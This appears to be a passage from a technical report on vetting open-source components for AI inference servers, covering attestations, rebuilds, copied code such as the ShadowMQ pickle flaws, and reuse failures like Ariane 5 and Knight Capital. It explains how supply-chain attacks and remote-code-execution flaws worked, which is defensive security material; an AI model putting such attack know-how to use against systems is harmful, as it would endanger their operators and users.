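A valid attestation can also accompany malicious code. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files under the names of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to an analysis by SLSA (2026), an industry framework that grades how well build systems resist tampering, one of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own permissions. The attackers used it to plant files in a cache that builds reuse, and the release workflow later loaded them. Their code then took the release workflow's temporary credentials from memory and published the packages. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, because the packages came from that workflow.

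The SLSA project disputes reports that the compromised TanStack packages had attestations at its Build Level 3. At Level 2, which npm's built-in provenance reaches, a hosted service runs the build and signs the statement. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot affect another and that build steps cannot reach the signing credentials, and TanStack's build met neither condition. SLSA has an interest in defending its own levels, but its argument holds for the poisoned cache, which Level 3 forbids. It acknowledges that the careless workflow that let the attackers in is outside its scope. It also acknowledges that a project on GitHub reaches Level 3 by calling a shared workflow, so users must trust whoever controls that workflow.

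A rule that accepts packages only from the expected repository and workflow would have let these through. Checking the build status would have exposed them, since both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and a failed run should not publish anything. Standard tools for checking attestations ignore the run's status, but a vetter can find the run from the details in the attestation and see whether it failed.

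### Comparing the package with the repository

To compare files, a vetter unpacks the package, fetches the repository at the commit for that release, and checks each file in the package against its counterpart. Pohl and colleagues describe an earlier study of 2,438 popular Python packages in which 65% of 93,252 published files differed from the linked repository. Most differences probably come from ordinary preparation, such as a tool that writes the version number into a file, so flagging every difference would be useless.

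Ignoring harmless differences between a package and its source leaves far fewer releases for a person to examine. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, removed comments and formatting from the Python files in published wheels and in the source code that two rebuilding tools had selected, then compared hashes. Every Python file in the wheel matched a file in the source for 83.9% of the releases that one tool had rebuilt and 93.8% of those that the other had. For each unmatched file, the vetter needs to know which tool generated it and, if it was copied from elsewhere, whether it matches the original, a check that would have exposed the altered script in XZ Utils.

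The vetter also has to pick the right commit. Maintainers usually mark a release with a tag, a label such as 1.5.2, but they can move the tag to another commit later. An attestation can also point to the wrong commit. The one for freezegun 1.5.2, a Python testing package, pointed to the commit that started the release workflow. The workflow then changed the version number in a later commit, so rebuilding from the attested commit produced version 1.5.1.

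A match shows that the readable files in the package are also in the public repository, where other people have had the chance to read them. It does not cover compiled files, which have no readable counterpart. It also does not show that the source is sound. In February 2024 Tan also put a stray full stop into a build file in XZ Utils' repository, which turned off the detection of Landlock, a Linux feature that confines what a program can do. The full stop was in both the repository and the package, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

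### Rebuilding the package independently

In an independent rebuild, someone builds a new package from the source code on a separate machine and compares it with the published one. If the two match, nobody added anything on the original build machine or during the upload. This check would have caught the malicious code in ultralytics and TanStack, where the release code in the repositories was clean.

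Comparing a published package with a rebuild works only if the rebuild starts from the right source files. GNU Guix, a Linux system, has a command for comparing a user's builds with the official ones. According to a message on a GNU (2024) mailing list, this comparison would have missed the XZ backdoor because both builds start from the same release archive, so the backdoor would be in both or neither. Arch Linux switched to building XZ 5.6.1 from the repository on 28 March.

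A build is reproducible if the same source code, built in the same environment by the same instructions, always gives an identical file. Solarin and colleagues call a build verifiable if an outsider who has only the published package can find out the source, environment and instructions, and can then produce an equivalent file. A build can be reproducible on the developer's own machine and still not be verifiable, because nobody else knows which compiler version that machine has. Pohl and colleagues use "verifiable" in an older sense, for rebuilds that may differ in unimportant details.

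Linux distributions such as Debian build packages on their own machines and record how, which makes the packages easier to check. On PyPI and npm, maintainers build packages wherever they like. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release, as of May 2026, of 34,005 packages from four registries. Their software looked for the source commit in the attestation and in data inside the package. If neither had it, the software matched tags, version numbers and dates. It then rebuilt each package with the registry's standard commands and compared the result with the published version at three levels. The strictest required identical files, the next allowed differences in archive metadata such as timestamps, and the loosest also allowed differences in a fixed list of files and fields that never run.

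These are the results for packages without provenance attestations. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Registry | Rebuilt and compared | Matched, of those compared | Matched, of all sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Solarin and colleagues built each package twice with their own settings, and at least 93% of the pairs in every registry were identical. Most of the builds were therefore reproducible, and the difficulty was finding out how the maintainers had built their packages. Crates.io does best partly because Rust packages contain a record of the source commit. The figures exclude packages without a usable link to a public repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of each registry, so the share of all packages that anyone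 can verify is smaller. Better software could raise that share.

Packages with attestations did better. On npm, for example, the share of completed rebuilds that matched rose from 52.9% to 73.2%. To test whether the attestations were the reason, the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using them. Using the attestations added at most 3.6 percentage points on any registry. Projects that publish attestations seem to have more orderly builds anyway, so a vetter shouldn't expect an attestation to supply everything a rebuild needs.

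The researchers also traced 134 mismatches to their causes, and all fourteen kinds of cause were ordinary differences between builds. The most common was a different version of a build tool. For example, the published tidesurf package was built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that turns Python-like code into C, but the rebuild fetched 3.2.6 because the project didn't require a specific version. Rerunning each project's own release workflow improved the result for only 5 of 210 packages.

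Dietrich and White studied only Python, but in more depth. They took 12,180 recent releases of popular PyPI packages, excluded those with compiled parts, and ran the remaining 10,449 through two existing tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild. macaron produced a wheel for 68.0% of them and oss-rebuild for 56.5%. macaron could not identify the source repository or commit in 41.9% of its failures. Either tool can fail on packages that an AI team needs. oss-rebuild failed on one release of LiteLLM because it did not support the build tool, and macaron failed on another because a required version of a build tool was unavailable.

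Only 15.4% of macaron's wheels and 19.1% of oss-rebuild's were identical to the published ones. A team that investigated every mismatch would spend nearly all its time on harmless ones, and its engineers would stop taking the alarms seriously. Dietrich and White therefore wrote a tool, daleq4py, that reduces each wheel to a list of facts, including the hash of each file and its metadata entries. It then applies fixed rules to discard differences that cannot affect what the package does, such as comments, line endings and the version of a trusted build tool. If the remaining facts match, the tool treats the wheels as equivalent and records the rules it applied.

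Among releases whose Python source matched, daleq4py accepted 60.2% of macaron's wheels and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's. Those wheels make up about 34% and 42% of all 10,449 releases. A rule that discarded too much could hide planted code, and although people have reviewed the rules, no program has proved them correct. The 2,372 macaron wheels that still differed are not evidence of attacks, and a person would need to examine each one to find out why it differed.

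Most teams cannot rebuild hundreds of packages themselves, but they can download them from an independent rebuilder, which compiles packages from source on its own machines and publishes the results. SLSA's analysis recommends this because a poisoned cache at the original project does not affect the rebuilder. Teams then have to trust the rebuilder's machines instead of the project's.

### Packages with C++, Rust or CUDA parts

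The components that do most of the computing in an AI server are the hardest to rebuild from source. PyTorch and vLLM contain C++ and code for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, and other packages have parts in Rust. Dietrich and White excluded 1,731 releases with compiled parts because neither of their tools can build these. The shop could try such tools on a pure-Python package like fastapi, but not on PyTorch, pyzmq or Pillow.

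A compiler can translate the same source code into many valid sets of machine instructions. The result depends on the compiler's version and settings, the target processor and the libraries on the build machine. A rebuilder needs to match all of these to get the same file, and CUDA adds a GPU compiler with its own versions and settings. Projects rarely record the full set, and old tools can be hard to obtain. Pohl and colleagues cite a 2014 attempt to rebuild 16 versions of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, in which some build tools were not free and older versions of the program needed older tools.

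Rules like those in daleq4py help little with compiled files. It is easy to strip comments from a Python file and compare the rest, but a different compiler version can change instructions throughout a library, which would make a few planted instructions hard to spot. Solarin and colleagues found that wheels with compiled extensions matched far less often than pure-Python ones.

An earlier study that Pohl and colleagues review found that compiled extensions made no difference to reproducibility. This is compatible with the result from Solarin and colleagues, who had to match someone else's build without knowing the compiler. The earlier study built the same source repeatedly under varied conditions and compared its own builds with each other, so its result suggests that the build tools for Python extensions are consistent. The obstacle for AI packages is therefore probably missing records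 more than unpredictable compilers, and a project could remove much of it by publishing the exact build environment with each release.

Until projects do that, a team that needs more assurance can compile the package from the repository on its own isolated machine and deploy the result. That avoids any tampering in the published wheel, but it takes more work, and the team must rebuild the package after every security fix.

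### Tampered compilers

Rebuilding a package requires a compiler, and someone may have tampered with the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this point in a Turing Award lecture published in 1984. An attacker could alter a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. A second alteration could make the compiler add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker could then delete every trace from the compiler's source code, and each new version built with the old one would still add the backdoor. Reading the source code of either program would not reveal the tampering. Two people who rebuilt the login program with this compiler would get identical files, both with the backdoor.

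Dietrich and White mention diverse double-compiling as an early countermeasure. It tests a compiler that was compiled by itself. The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should do what the source specifies, but its machine code will differ from the suspect's because a different compiler produced it. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect has not been tampered with and its builds are reproducible, the final file will be identical to the suspect. A match therefore rules out tampering unless the second compiler has the same tampering, which is unlikely if different people wrote it.

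A build backend, the tool such as setuptools that assembles a Python wheel, could alter a package just as a compiler can alter a model's output. Because daleq4py can accept a wheel made by a different trusted backend, a match also reduces the need to trust the project's own backend. Debian's developers had a similar worry after the XZ backdoor was discovered. On 30 March 2024 they stopped building packages and reinstalled their build machines from Debian's stable release, in case the malicious library had escaped its sandbox and altered those machines.

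## Tracing copied and modified code back to its original

A package can match its public repository exactly and still contain another project's mistakes, because developers often copy files from one repository into another. One file in SGLang, an open-source inference server that many companies use, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". The vLLM code had a serious flaw, which SGLang's developers copied too. To find such cases, a vetter has to work out which parts of a component came from elsewhere and what has happened to the originals since.

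### Why scanners miss copies

A scanner looks up each package in the inventory by name and version. vLLM's flaw became public in May 2025, and OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) lists it under vLLM's repository with vLLM's version numbers. A scanner that looks up SGLang doesn't find that entry, even though the same code is on the machine.

Some vulnerability databases list flawed commits as well as versions, but they can still miss flaws in forks. A fork shares upstream's commits up to the point where it split off. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so the commits that the fork's own developers add have identifiers that don't exist upstream. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Did You Forkget It?* that OSV covers only commits in the upstream repository, so it wrongly reports no vulnerabilities for the fork's later commits.

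Copies also tend to go months without the fixes made to the original code. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) cites a study of modified copies in which fixes took a median of 27 weeks to arrive. It also cites a count of 6,292 npm packages that contain an undeclared copy of another package. Of these, 207 had known flaws that npm's audit command could not detect. By another estimate it cites, dependency analysis can detect only 2.43% of the copying between projects.

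*Beyond Dependencies* (2024) found that large projects also copy code, and that together they had reused more than 11% of the file versions in its data. Only 31.8% of the copied files in its sample came from large projects, so the original is often in a small project, which may never publish a security advisory.

### Comparing three versions

Finding the original is easiest when the copy still names it, as SGLang's file does. If it doesn't, the message on the file's earliest commit may name the source. The command `git log --follow` lists the commits that changed a file, even across renames. A vetter can also search public code for distinctive text. For example, vLLM's message-queue file has a comment about using a 24 MiB buffer to hold "grammar bitmask tensors for large batches". Finding the same comment in another project would be strong evidence of copying.

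Unchanged files can be traced more quickly. Software Heritage, a public archive of code from more than 400 million projects, gives each file an identifier computed from its contents, so an exact copy has the same identifier as the original. Alexopoulos and colleagues used a similar idea to trace compiled libraries inside Python packages. Packaging tools edit a library's metadata when they copy it from an operating-system package but don't change its machine code, so the researchers hashed the machine code and looked for the same hash in old operating-system packages. They found the exact origin in 73.4% of cases overall, and in 94.9% of the cases where the library had at least one CVE.

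Next, the vetter finds the version the developers copied, called the base. For a fork, the command `git merge-base` finds the last commit that both projects share. For a pasted file, the vetter compares the copy with each older version of the original and picks the closest match that existed when the copy first appeared.

In this invented example, the shop's server contains a small file for receiving messages from other machines. A developer copied it from an open-source project a year ago, and the table shows the two lines that have changed since.

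| Version | Opening the socket | Reading a message |
|---|---|---|
| Base (upstream a year ago) | `sock.bind(f"tcp://{host}:{port}")` | `obj = pickle.loads(sock.recv())` |
| The shop's copy | `sock.bind(f"tcp://*:{port}")` | `obj = pickle.loads(sock.recv())` |
| Upstream today | `sock.bind(f"tcp://{host}:{port}")` | `obj = msgpack.unpackb(sock.recv())` |

If the vetter compared the copy only with today's upstream version, both lines would differ and the vetter couldn't tell who had changed which. Comparing each with the base, the earlier version they both came from, shows that the shop changed the first line and upstream changed the second.

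The shop's change is new code that nobody upstream has reviewed. The asterisk makes the socket accept connections on every network the machine is attached to, while the original accepted them only at one chosen address. A developer may have done this to get past a connection error. Upstream's change replaces pickle, which can run commands contained in a message, with msgpack, a format that holds only data. The shop's copy lacks that fix, so anyone who can reach the port can run commands on the server. The vetter has to consider the two sets of changes together as well as separately, because the shop's edit made the missing fix much more serious.

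A fork can have thousands of differences from the original project, so it helps to start with the original's published security fixes. Lefeuvre and colleagues read the description of each flaw and the commit that repaired it, then checked whether each changed passage was missing from the fork. They also looked for other repairs with the same effect, since the fork's developers may have fixed the flaw differently.

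### ShadowMQ

Large models often run on several GPUs or machines, which have to exchange messages. Many inference servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library that Python programs use through the package pyzmq. In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, examined Llama Stack, Meta's framework for applications that use its Llama models. They found that it received messages with pyzmq's function `recv_pyobj`, which passes whatever arrives to pickle, a Python module that can run code while loading data. The sockets required no authentication, so anyone who could connect to one could run code on the machine.

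Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. By the time Oligo published its full account in November 2025, the projects had responded as follows.

| Project | CVE | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Had turned off the affected engine by default but did not repair it |
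| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | None |

There is direct evidence that some of these projects copied code. SGLang's file names vLLM as its source, and Oligo traced Max Server's code to both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo found the flaw first in Llama, but its report doesn't show that vLLM or NVIDIA copied from Meta, although The Hacker News, a security news site, called the Llama flaw the root cause. Their developers may have made the same mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` is convenient and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about it. A vetter therefore has to search for the dangerous pattern as well as for copies. Searching for `recv_pyobj` alone isn't enough, because some projects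 receive the bytes with one function and call `pickle.loads` themselves.

Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. It identified the sockets by ZeroMQ's opening bytes, which don't show whether the program behind the socket uses pickle, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown.

vLLM's flaw was harder to exploit than Meta's. It affected only the older of vLLM's two engines, V0, and only when V0 split a model across several machines. The secondary machines connected to the primary one, so an attacker had to take over the primary or redirect the traffic between them. The maintainers called a repair "fairly invasive" and advised users to keep the machines on a secure network. The records disagree on which releases are affected. The CVE record gives 0.8.5.post1 as the last one, probably because it was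 the newest at the time, whereas OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) lists every release from 0.5.2 to 0.9.2. A scanner that relied on the CVE record would miss a server running 0.9.2.

The file still had the same pattern in June 2026, in the source code that vLLM publishes with its documentation. The function that receives messages from other machines passes them to `pickle.loads`. vLLM's *Security* page warns that traffic between machines is insecure by default and that users must put the machines on an isolated network. The code opens a network socket for these messages only when a process that reads them is on another machine, so the shop's single server would not use it. But a developer who copied the file into another project would get the code without the warning.

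### What happened after November 2025

TensorRT-LLM had the flaw in all versions before 0.18.2, according to GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. NVIDIA fixed it with an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects messages with the wrong code, so outsiders can't send pickle data unless they obtain the key. In May 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded another unsafe-deserialization flaw in versions before 1.2, this time in the program's MPI server (*CVE-2025-33255*, 2026). Nobody seems to have reported a fix for the first flaw in Sarathi-Serve, a research framework.

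SGLang has had the most trouble. In March 2026 CERT/CC reported three more flaws involving pickle. Two were in the modules for serving multimodal models and for running a model's encoder separately. Orca Security, which found them, reported that their sockets accepted connections on every network interface without authentication. The third was in a script that replays crash records. Version 0.5.10 fixed all three, but a report by Antiproof describes another flaw, CVE-2026-7301, in the multimodal scheduler. The scheduler's socket accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but every serving example in SGLang's installation guide opens it to all networks. Someone who checked only the default settings in the code would have judged it safe.

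CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, describes another vulnerability, an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket in a backup feature. The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, but `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, the setting that enables pickle for internal messages, was still on by default. They had not replied to CERT/CC, and there was no patch.

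Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws, again without patches. One let attackers get past SafeUnpickler, SGLang's restricted version of the pickle loader, because its list of dangerous functions to block was incomplete. A list of permitted functions would have been safer, because omitting a function would then cause an error instead of letting an attacker in.

None of the modules in the 2026 reports is the file that SGLang adapted from vLLM. They may contain copies of older SGLang code or new code with the same mistake. Either way, repairing the copied file would not have made SGLang safe, and vetters needed to search each later release for pickle calls on network data.

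### How code-clone detection works

If someone has removed the header or rewritten parts of the code, the vetter needs a tool that recognises similar code. Researchers divide code clones into four types. Type 1 clones differ only in spacing and comments. Type 2 clones also differ in names, values or data types, and Type 3 clones also have added, removed or altered statements. Type 4 clones do the same job with differently written code. Hashing the code after removing comments and spaces finds Type 1 clones, but the other types need looser comparisons, which produce more false matches.

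Similarity alone can't show whether a copy is still vulnerable. *VulCoCo* (Bui, Tun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from FreeType, the font library. The flawed code rejects a list in a font file if `a + 8 * b > size`, where `a` is the list's position, `b` is the number of entries and `size` is the size of the table that holds the list. Suppose `size` is 1,000, `a` is 100 and `b` is 536,870,912. Then `8 * b` is exactly 2 to the power of 32, which a 32-bit number can't hold, so it becomes 0. The sum is 100, and the program accepts a list far too long for the table. The repaired code checks that `a` isn't larger than `size`, then rejects the list if `b > (size - a) / 8`. The right-hand side is about 112, so the program rejects this list. The two versions are so similar that an ordinary clone detector would match a copy to either.

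VulCoCo, a tool by Bui and colleagues, splits each repository into functions and uses a machine-learning model to convert each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar code. It keeps the functions whose embeddings closely match those of known vulnerable functions, but discards any that are closer to the repaired version. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then compares each remaining function with the vulnerable and repaired versions to determine whether the flaw is still there.

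The tool found a copy that older detectors had missed. A function in the program `file` enlarged a block of memory without checking whether the size calculation could overflow. The reverse-engineering project radare2 had a copy of the function with a different name and layout but the same unchecked calculation.

Bui and colleagues tested VulCoCo on 1,000 clones, five each of 100 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Its mean average precision, a score that rises when a tool ranks true matches above false ones, was up to 119% higher than that of earlier tools. The test may favour VulCoCo, because Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the harder clones and judged them. The results on real projects are more convincing. The team proposed 400 repairs to 284 open-source projects, and by 7 June 2025 maintainers had accepted 75, which led to 15 new CVEs. The other 325 are not necessarily all errors,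 since maintainers may not have looked at them.

ShadowMQ would have been difficult to find with VulCoCo. It needs a repaired function to compare with, and vLLM's maintainers had decided not to repair theirs. VulCoCo's tests also covered C, C++ and Java, while the ShadowMQ code is Python. Finally, it examines one function at a time, but in vLLM's file one function opens the socket and another unpickles the messages, so neither shows the whole problem by itself.

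### How often forks lack upstream fixes

Lefeuvre and colleagues traced fixes through commit histories instead of comparing code. Their method starts at the commit that introduced a flaw and follows all its descendants across public repositories. A commit counts as repaired if it is the fix or descends from it. Their example is PANDA, a program-analysis tool that began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and has rarely merged upstream changes for over a decade. QEMU's first Git commit already contained CVE-2019-13164, which QEMU's developers later fixed. PANDA's history does not include that fix, so the method marks its latest version as possibly vulnerable.

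Starting from 7,162 repositories with known flaws, the researchers found possibly vulnerable commits in 2.2 million forks. In 1.7 million of these (77.7%), the latest commit on some branch still lacked a fix. Most are probably personal copies that nobody else uses, since only 1,364 had more than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks) and more than ten forks of their own. The researchers then focused on serious flaws in popular, active forks. They discarded cases where the fork no longer had a file that the upstream fix changed, which removed 43% of the remaining candidates.

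The researchers checked 195 combinations of a fork and a flaw by hand, and the fix was missing in 135, or 69%. Two forks accounted for more than half of the cases, and without them the figure was 60%. The prototype alone would have been right only 41% of the time, because it often missed single upstream fixes that a fork's developers had copied into their own history. Thirteen maintainers' replies confirmed nine flaws and rejected four. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws, and they could not estimate how many the method missed.

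A smaller study cited there used clone detection on 16 forks of two blockchain projects and found unpatched flaws in 13. None of these studies focuses on AI software, so they don't give a rate for forks of inference servers. They do show that a vetter should expect a popular fork to be missing some fixes and should ask its maintainers for a list of the fixes they have applied.

### When copying is worth the cost

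Copying code is often sensible. A developer who needs only vLLM's message queue can copy it instead of installing all of vLLM and its 69 declared dependencies. A copy also stays the same until the team changes it, so it isn't affected by code planted in a later upstream release, as happened with LiteLLM. The team can repair the copy without waiting for anyone, so a project with its own copy of vLLM's queue could have replaced pickle in May 2025, even though vLLM's maintainers had chosen not to. Oligo attributes the spread of ShadowMQ partly to pressure for performance, which leads AI projects to borrow from each other instead of designing everything from scratch.

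A team that copies code becomes its maintainer, usually without planning to. Most of the maintainers who replied to Lefeuvre and colleagues acknowledged the flaw but lacked the resources to fix it. But Sony's developers, who maintain a version of the Linux kernel for Xperia phones, fixed theirs within days. Copying can also separate code from its licence. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* cites an estimate that 9.4% of copied blocks of Java code may violate the original's licence.

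Whether to copy code or install it as a package depends on what the code does. A short function that formats dates will rarely need a security fix, so copying it does little harm. Code that reads network messages, parses untrusted files or performs encryption needs ongoing fixes, and installing it as a package is usually safer because scanners can then report its flaws. A fork makes sense if someone on the team has time to merge upstream releases. Merging is easier if the team makes few changes of its own and offers the useful ones to upstream, since it no longer has to maintain any that upstream accepts.

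For any code it copies, a team should record the source repository, the exact commit, the date, its own changes and the person who will watch for upstream fixes. This takes a few minutes at the time of copying. Without the record, a vetter has to reconstruct the information from comments and old versions, and may not manage it.

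## Checking old code against its new use

A team can trace every component to its origin, apply every upstream fix and still run a dangerous system, because unchanged code that was safe in its original use can be unsafe in a new one. Whoever vets the code has to compare the conditions it was written for with those in the product.

### The table of assumptions

The vetter can find most of the differences by answering five questions for both the old use and the new one: who supplies the input, who can reach the code, what range of values it can receive, what isolates it from the rest of the system, and which of its features the product needs. Here are the answers for pickle, the Python format that can run commands when a program loads a file.

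| Question | Old use: saving one's own work | New use: loading a model from a hub |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input? | The same person or program, earlier | Anyone with an account on the hub |
| Who can reach the code? | People who can write files on the machine | Anyone who can persuade a user to load a model |
| What range of values? | Objects that the program itself saved | Any sequence of pickle instructions |
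| What isolation? | Little, and little needed | Often none, on a machine with GPUs and passwords |
| Which features are needed? | Rebuilding almost any Python object | Reading named arrays of numbers |

Answers about the code's original use come from its documentation, early announcements and tests, since developers usually test the inputs they expect. Answers about the new use should come from the running product, including its network settings and logs, because people often change a system after writing its design document. Authors leave many assumptions unstated, so some questions will have no answer, and the vetter should treat a missing answer as a difference. Where the answers differ, the team can test the code under the new conditions, restrict the new use until it resembles the old one, or choose another component.

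### From pickle to safer model formats

Pickle's entries differ in every row, and the row on features suggests the remedy. People who exchange models need arrays of numbers, not a format that can rebuild any Python object. Pickle became a model format through convenience, because PyTorch's `torch.save` uses it.

Hugging Face released Safetensors in 2022 as a replacement. A Safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow it. The loader only copies numbers into memory, so a file cannot name a function for it to call. Trail of Bits reviewed the loader's code in 2023 and found no flaw that let a file run commands.

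Millions of pickle files were already in circulation, so PyTorch's developers also restricted the old loader. With `weights_only` turned on, `torch.load` accepts only a short list of harmless types and functions. They made this the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Three months later they disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run code in versions before 2.6 even with the option on.

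Safetensors has not ended the problem, because it stores only arrays and people still tend to use pickle to save the complete state of a training run, including its settings and other Python objects. Some scripts also set `weights_only` to false because an old file won't load otherwise. A vetter can find these scripts with a text search. A model in Safetensors form can still come with its own Python files, which need a separate check.

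### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off its path about 40 seconds into its first flight, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, then broke up and exploded. An independent Inquiry Board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's motion and orientation. One of its routines aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, when its results were no longer useful. The designers did this so that controllers could restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need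 the feature, but its developers kept it, presumably because they preferred not to change software that worked.

The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 4's developers had identified seven conversions where a number might be too large. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit processor load, reasoning that those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the velocity figure on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded the 16-bit range.

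The software shut down the unit after the error because its designers had expected such errors to come from random hardware faults, which a backup unit can cover. But the backup ran the same program on the same data and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

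In an assumption table, the old column for the range of values would have listed Ariane 4's trajectory. The new column would have been blank because the companies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no explanation of why three conversions had been left unprotected, so a later reader could not have seen that this decision depended on the rocket. After the accident, simulations with the real flight data reproduced the failure, which suggests that a test with Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed it.

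Most of the Board's advice applies to any reused component. The first item in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to switch off the alignment routine after lift-off, with the general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". The next is to test the complete system with realistic input. That test had been skipped, and Furniss reported in Flight International that the new measures could cost up to $320 million and would delay the next flight well into 1997.

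### Knight Capital

Ariane's unneeded routine ran on every flight, but Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had one that had not run for nine years. Knight's SMARS program split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in its October 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

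SMARS contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop, and did not retest the feature.

In July 2012 Knight added code for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and the developers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Feldman notes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* that no other technician checked.

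On 1 August 2012 orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. While processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg there as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

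Knight lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The firm wrote this code itself, so the case is not about open-source software, and a complete deployment would have prevented the loss. But missing one server caused harm only because the old feature was still there and the flag had a new meaning. An adopter of outside code faces the same risk when an upgrade changes what a setting does and one machine keeps the old version.

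### Finding dormant features

To find dormant features like Power Peg, a vetter lists everything that can switch code on: command-line options, environment variables, configuration files, fields in a request and markers inside a file. The vetter also records who controls each one, because an option that only the administrator can set is a smaller concern than a field that any customer can fill in. Only the administrator can set SGLang's `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC`, but it is on by default, so the pickle code runs unless somebody knows to turn it off.

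A team can look for unused code by running the component on a typical day's requests with a coverage tool, which records the lines that execute. Much of the code that never ran will be error handling the product needs, so a person has to sort the results. The safest way to deal with an unneeded feature is to remove its code, as Knight should have done with Power Peg. Adopters of outside code often can't do that without maintaining a fork, so they usually turn the feature off or block requests that use it. They should then try to trigger the feature, because a setting does not always do what its name suggests.

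### Video links in vLLM

In February 2026 vLLM's maintainers disclosed that a stranger could take over some vLLM servers by sending a link to a malicious video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) rates the vulnerability 9.8 out of 10. It affects only servers that run a model that accepts video, on vLLM versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

The code at fault was several layers below vLLM. When a request contains a video link, vLLM downloads the file and passes it to OpenCV, which decodes it with its bundled copy of FFmpeg. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), that copy was from the 5.1 series, first released in 2022. FFmpeg can decode video frames stored as JPEG 2000, an image format common in digital cinema and archives but rare on the web. An attacker could make the JPEG 2000 decoder write past the end of its memory. A separate mistake in how vLLM reported bad images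 revealed a memory address, which made the first flaw much easier to exploit. Together, the two flaws let an attacker run commands on the server.

The table compares vLLM with a desktop program that uses the same decoder.

| Question | Old use: a desktop video program | New use: vLLM with a video model |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the input? | The user, who picks a file | Anyone who sends a request, through a link |
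| Who can reach the code? | People using that computer | By default, anyone who can connect to the server |
| What range of values? | Mostly files from cameras and editing software | Any bytes, including files made to break the decoder |
| What isolation? | The user's own account | The inference server's permissions |
| Which features are needed? | Many formats, including old ones | Probably a few common formats |

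The overflow is a bug in both the old use and the new one. A desktop user could also open a malicious video, and FFmpeg's developers would want to fix the bug whoever used the software. The new use made it far more serious because an attacker no longer has to persuade anyone to open a file. Requiring an API key, a password that a program sends with each request, was not enough, because one of vLLM's routes processed the video before checking the key.

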